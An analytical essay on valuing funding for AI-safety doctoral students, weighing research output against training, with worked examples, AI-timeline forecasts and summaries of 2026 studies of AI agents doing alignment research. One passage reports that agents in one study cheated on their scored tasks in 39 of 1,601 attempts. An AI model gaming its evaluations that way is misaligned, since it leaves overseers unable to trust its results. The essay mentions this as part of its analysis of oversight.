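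GiveWell's earlier *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) comes closer to describing two separate values. It says that the value of a $1,186,000 grant for AI safety projects lay in the additional projects' output and in the less tangible benefits of supporting the field's first formal call for proposals. These benefits were broader than student training, but the reasoning is the same.

The argument for valuing output and training separately is that a combined score hides the difference between a student who published a lot by running an adviser's experiments and one who learned a lot from an idea that failed. A funder who sees only that score may push advisers to give all their students safe projects.

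But a funder with both goals can excuse poor results by saying the grant was for training if the students publish little, or for the papers if they all leave the field. It can avoid this by setting a separate target for each goal before it spends the money.

Output and training could also be hard to separate in practice. *The role of academia in AI safety*, a forum post, argues that publishing papers gives researchers the close feedback they need to make progress. If so, writing a paper is part of the training. The two can still be valued separately, because six months of work can produce a useful finding but teach the student very little, or the reverse.

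Valuing output and training separately is the best of the three positions for record-keeping. It doesn't establish which value is larger, though, so a funder who must choose between a prolific group and one that trains people well still has to compare the two.

### An estimate of each value

The comparison is possible if both values are in the same unit, here one typical student paper:

output value = papers × counterfactual share

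training value = chance of staying in the field × extra output per year due to training × useful years after graduation

The counterfactual share is the student's counterfactual contribution divided by the number of papers.

In a hypothetical case, a student publishes four papers, and half of that research would not have happened otherwise. The output value is 4 × 0.5 = 2 papers. The student has a 40% chance of staying in alignment, and the training adds one paper a year for as long as the student stays. Over N useful years, the training value is 0.4 × N papers. The two values are equal at five useful years, after which the training is worth more.

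The break-even point moves a good deal when one input changes:

| Change to the invented case | Output value | Training value per useful year | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.4 | 5 years |
| Two papers instead of four | 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 years |
| Nobody else would have done any of the research | 4 | 0.4 | 10 years |
| 80% chance of staying in the field | 2 | 0.8 | 2.5 years |
| 20% chance of staying in the field | 2 | 0.2 | 10 years |
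| Training adds two papers a year | 2 | 0.8 | 2.5 years |
| Training adds one paper every four years | 2 | 0.1 | 20 years |

Changing several inputs at once has a far larger effect. An optimist about training might assume two papers, a counterfactual share of 0.5, an 80% chance of staying and two extra papers a year. Training then overtakes output in less than eight months. A sceptic might assume four papers that nobody else would have written, a 20% chance of staying and one extra paper every four years. Training then takes 80 years to overtake output. None of these assumptions is absurd by itself.

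Extra output is the least well-supported input, because no study has compared what people achieve with a doctorate to what they would have achieved without one. There is some causal evidence on how much students add to a department's output, but it is old and does not cover alignment.

Some developments raise one input and lower another. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* points out that academic interest in the subject could make a doctorate more worthwhile, because graduates can more easily find alignment jobs at universities, but also less worthwhile, because more people will do this kind of research anyway. If the chance of staying rises from 40% to 60% but the extra output falls from one paper a year to two-thirds of a paper, the training value does not change.

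The counterfactual share should also allow for what the student gave up. If the student turned down a job at an alignment non-profit and would have produced two papers' worth of research there by graduation, the net output value of the doctorate is zero, and its whole value would be in the training.

### When papers are not worth the same

The calculation so far gives every paper the same value. If each of a graduate's later papers is worth three student papers, the training value in the original case rises to the equivalent of 1.2 student papers a year and overtakes output after 20 months. If each later paper is worth only half a student paper, perhaps because early findings shape more of the research that follows, training takes ten years to overtake output.

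If a student's papers are on general machine learning and only loosely related to alignment, Leech's 80% discount reduces their output value from 2 to 0.4. If the graduate then works directly on alignment, the value of training overtakes that of output after one year. If the later work is just as loosely related, both values fall by 80% and the break-even point stays at five years.

Papers probably also vary widely in value. Suppose one paper in twenty is worth twenty ordinary papers and the other nineteen are worth nothing. The average value is still one ordinary paper, so the expected values don't change. But a student with four papers has an 81% chance of producing nothing of value. A group of twenty such students, about the number CHAI lists, would publish 80 papers and have less than a 2% chance of producing nothing of value. A funder can therefore learn something from a large group's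 output, but very little from one student's.

### Double counting

A student's paper can count as both output and training, since it may contain a finding that others use and the student may have learned to design experiments by writing it. A funder can count both, but needs separate evidence for each. Publication shows that reviewers accepted the paper, but not that the student learned anything, since a postdoc may have designed the study and the professor may have written it up. Evidence of training would be something the student does afterwards, such as planning the next study with less help.

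A funder can also count thesis chapters published after the doctorate twice, once in the total for the doctorate and again among the later papers credited to training. These chapters belong with the output, because the student did the research during the doctorate.

The funder should also count the student's cost only once. Suppose a doctorate costs $400,000, and its output is worth 2 papers and its training another 2. The cost is then $100,000 per paper. If the funder charges the full $400,000 to both output and training, each seems to cost $200,000 per paper, and the grant looks half as good as it is. If the funder charges it all to output, the training looks free, and almost any amount of it will seem worthwhile.

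A graduate's later research also needs funding. If a second funder pays the graduate's salary as a postdoc, that funder will probably report the new papers as its own output, while the first reports them as the result of its training grant. Each may deserve some of the credit, but adding up the two reports would count the same papers twice.

Leech avoided a similar problem by deciding where each group belonged. He estimated that perhaps a third of the research supported by effective altruism took place at universities, and he left that third out of his academic total. That total therefore excludes CHAI and can't be used to estimate what students in such groups produce.

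### How long human research may stay useful

A five-year doctorate that begins in autumn 2026 ends in autumn 2031. The number of useful years after that depends on when one more human researcher would no longer add anything to alignment. Forecasts of AI progress give very different dates for this.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system would be able to set its own research questions. A student who starts now would be about eighteen months into the doctorate in March 2028.

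The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates. In April and May 2026 the institute asked its panel when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median expert put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it does happen, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median for superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, was 2047.

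The panel's date of 2050 is for a system that does better than 90% of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could automate most alignment research long before it could replace lawyers and accountants, so 2050 is probably too late a date for alignment research. OpenAI's date of 2028 is the company's own target rather than a disinterested forecast. OpenAI also expects its automated researcher to work under human supervision, so people who can supervise it well might still be useful after 2028.

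The panel may also be underestimating the pace of progress. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

The table applies some of these dates to the invented case. It assumes that the student's papers appear evenly over the five years.

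| Human alignment research stops being useful | Useful years after graduation | Output value | Training value |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2036 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2039 | 8 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 2050 | 19 | 2 | 7.6 |

If the earliest date is right, there will be less output too, because the student will have done only 30% of the research by then. Gleave's reasoning is consistent with the second row. He thinks a doctorate looks unattractive to someone who expects transformative AI within five years, but much better to someone who expects it in ten, because that would leave about five years to work as a research lead.

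A funder can average over several possible dates. If March 2028, 2036 and 2050 are equally likely, the student will have eight useful years on average. The expected value is then 3.2 papers for training and about 1.5 for output, so training is worth about twice as much, even with a one-in-three chance of being worth nothing.

A funder might care most about the future in which AI advances fastest, because it would leave the least time to prevent a disaster. In that future, only the students' research output would have any value. So two funders who agree on how likely each future is could still disagree about whether students should start with quick alignment projects or spend a year learning the basics.

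### Can AI systems do students' research?

A student's counterfactual share falls if an AI system can do the same research. Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested how well AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks) can do research, and their results were very different.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to correct in small language models, such as deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs and obeying harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour, receive a score and then try again. The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method had closed.

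For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Agents that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction.

Each agent also cost only about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, plus the price of the computers that trained the models, compared with $1,200 for a single researcher's eight hours.

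The comparison was unfair to the human researchers, as the report acknowledges, because they could not test and revise their ideas. Each human idea got one attempt, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods, some of which will have scored well by luck. In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers 20%, but the 20% is an average across six researchers. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

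The study covered only faults that existing tests can measure. People still had to choose or build those tests and check for cheating, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner found in 39 of 1,601 attempts. They concede that their volunteers may not have been the best alignment researchers. They think the results support a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents find promising methods and people refine those methods.

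Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested something closer to a student's whole project. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. One paper was on the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was on detecting when data have changed. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agent's results as if for a leading conference.

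Both rejected them. One paper scored 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. But they dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach, and both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

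This study has serious limits too. It covered only two questions. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. A software fault reset one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, but Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model. They also disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help.

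Writing a conference paper in six days is also a harder test than most students face. Few first-year students could pass it, so the agents' failure doesn't show that students are still better value. A professor deciding whether to take a student needs to compare what they could do with agents alone to what they could do with both agents and a student.

A difference in tasks would explain the studies' different results. Agents did well when they could track their progress with a score, and badly when they had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. Students whose main job is to improve a score on an existing test are probably already largely replaceable. Students who choose questions and notice when an experiment proves nothing are harder to replace, at least with the models in these studies.

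Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research includes important tasks with no clear standard of success, and that human supervisors find many of these hard to check. Automated research could then contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and developers could wrongly conclude that a system is safe. This is a reason to be cautious about replacing people even where agents seem to do well. Human students also make mistakes, but a group that relies on copies of one model may repeat the same mistake in all of its results.

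In the invented case, if agents could do most of the student's work, the counterfactual share might fall from 0.5 to 0.1. The output value would drop to 0.4, and training would overtake it after one useful year. But the same agents might also shorten the period in which human researchers are useful, so automation does not necessarily strengthen the case for training.

AI agents could also change what students learn. Gleave thinks people develop good judgement by working on many projects and seeing which ideas succeed. Agents could let a student test ten ideas in the time one used to take. But if the agents also choose the tests and interpret the results, the student may get very little practice at either.

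### What a funder should record

Open Philanthropy attached a forecast to its 2016 grant, giving a 50% chance that, two years later, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of its technical advisers. A forecast like this is easy to check, but it hardly measures the students' papers and doesn't measure their careers at all.

A funder who values output should record what each student contributed to a paper and who else, including an AI agent, could have done that work. The best time to judge who else could do it is at the start of the project, because finished results look easier to replace than they were. The funder should also record the project's full cost, including computing, and any later uses of the finding, such as a company adopting a method.

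Judging student research as training requires a longer record, starting before the doctorate. The funder should ask new students what they would have done if they hadn't been offered a place, and keep in touch with applicants who narrowly missed one. During the doctorate, advisers could note who chose each question and who decided what to do when an experiment failed. Five years after graduation, the funder should find out whether the former students still work on alignment and whether they lead projects, including at companies that don't publish.

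A funder who values both output and training should record both, count the costs only once, and decide in advance how many papers now would be worth one more capable researcher later. A grant described only by topic leaves this open. The Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* reproduces Open Philanthropy's description of a $1,111,000 grant to Jacob Steinhardt to fund students working on robustness, value learning and other areas. The description doesn't specify whether a student who published nothing but became an excellent researcher would count as a success.

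Testing a forecast about students also requires enough students. Suppose a funder predicts that 40% of graduates will still be in alignment after five years, and only two out of ten are. If the true chance is 40%, two or fewer out of ten would still remain about one time in six. The funder would have to combine the records of several groups before concluding that the forecast was wrong.
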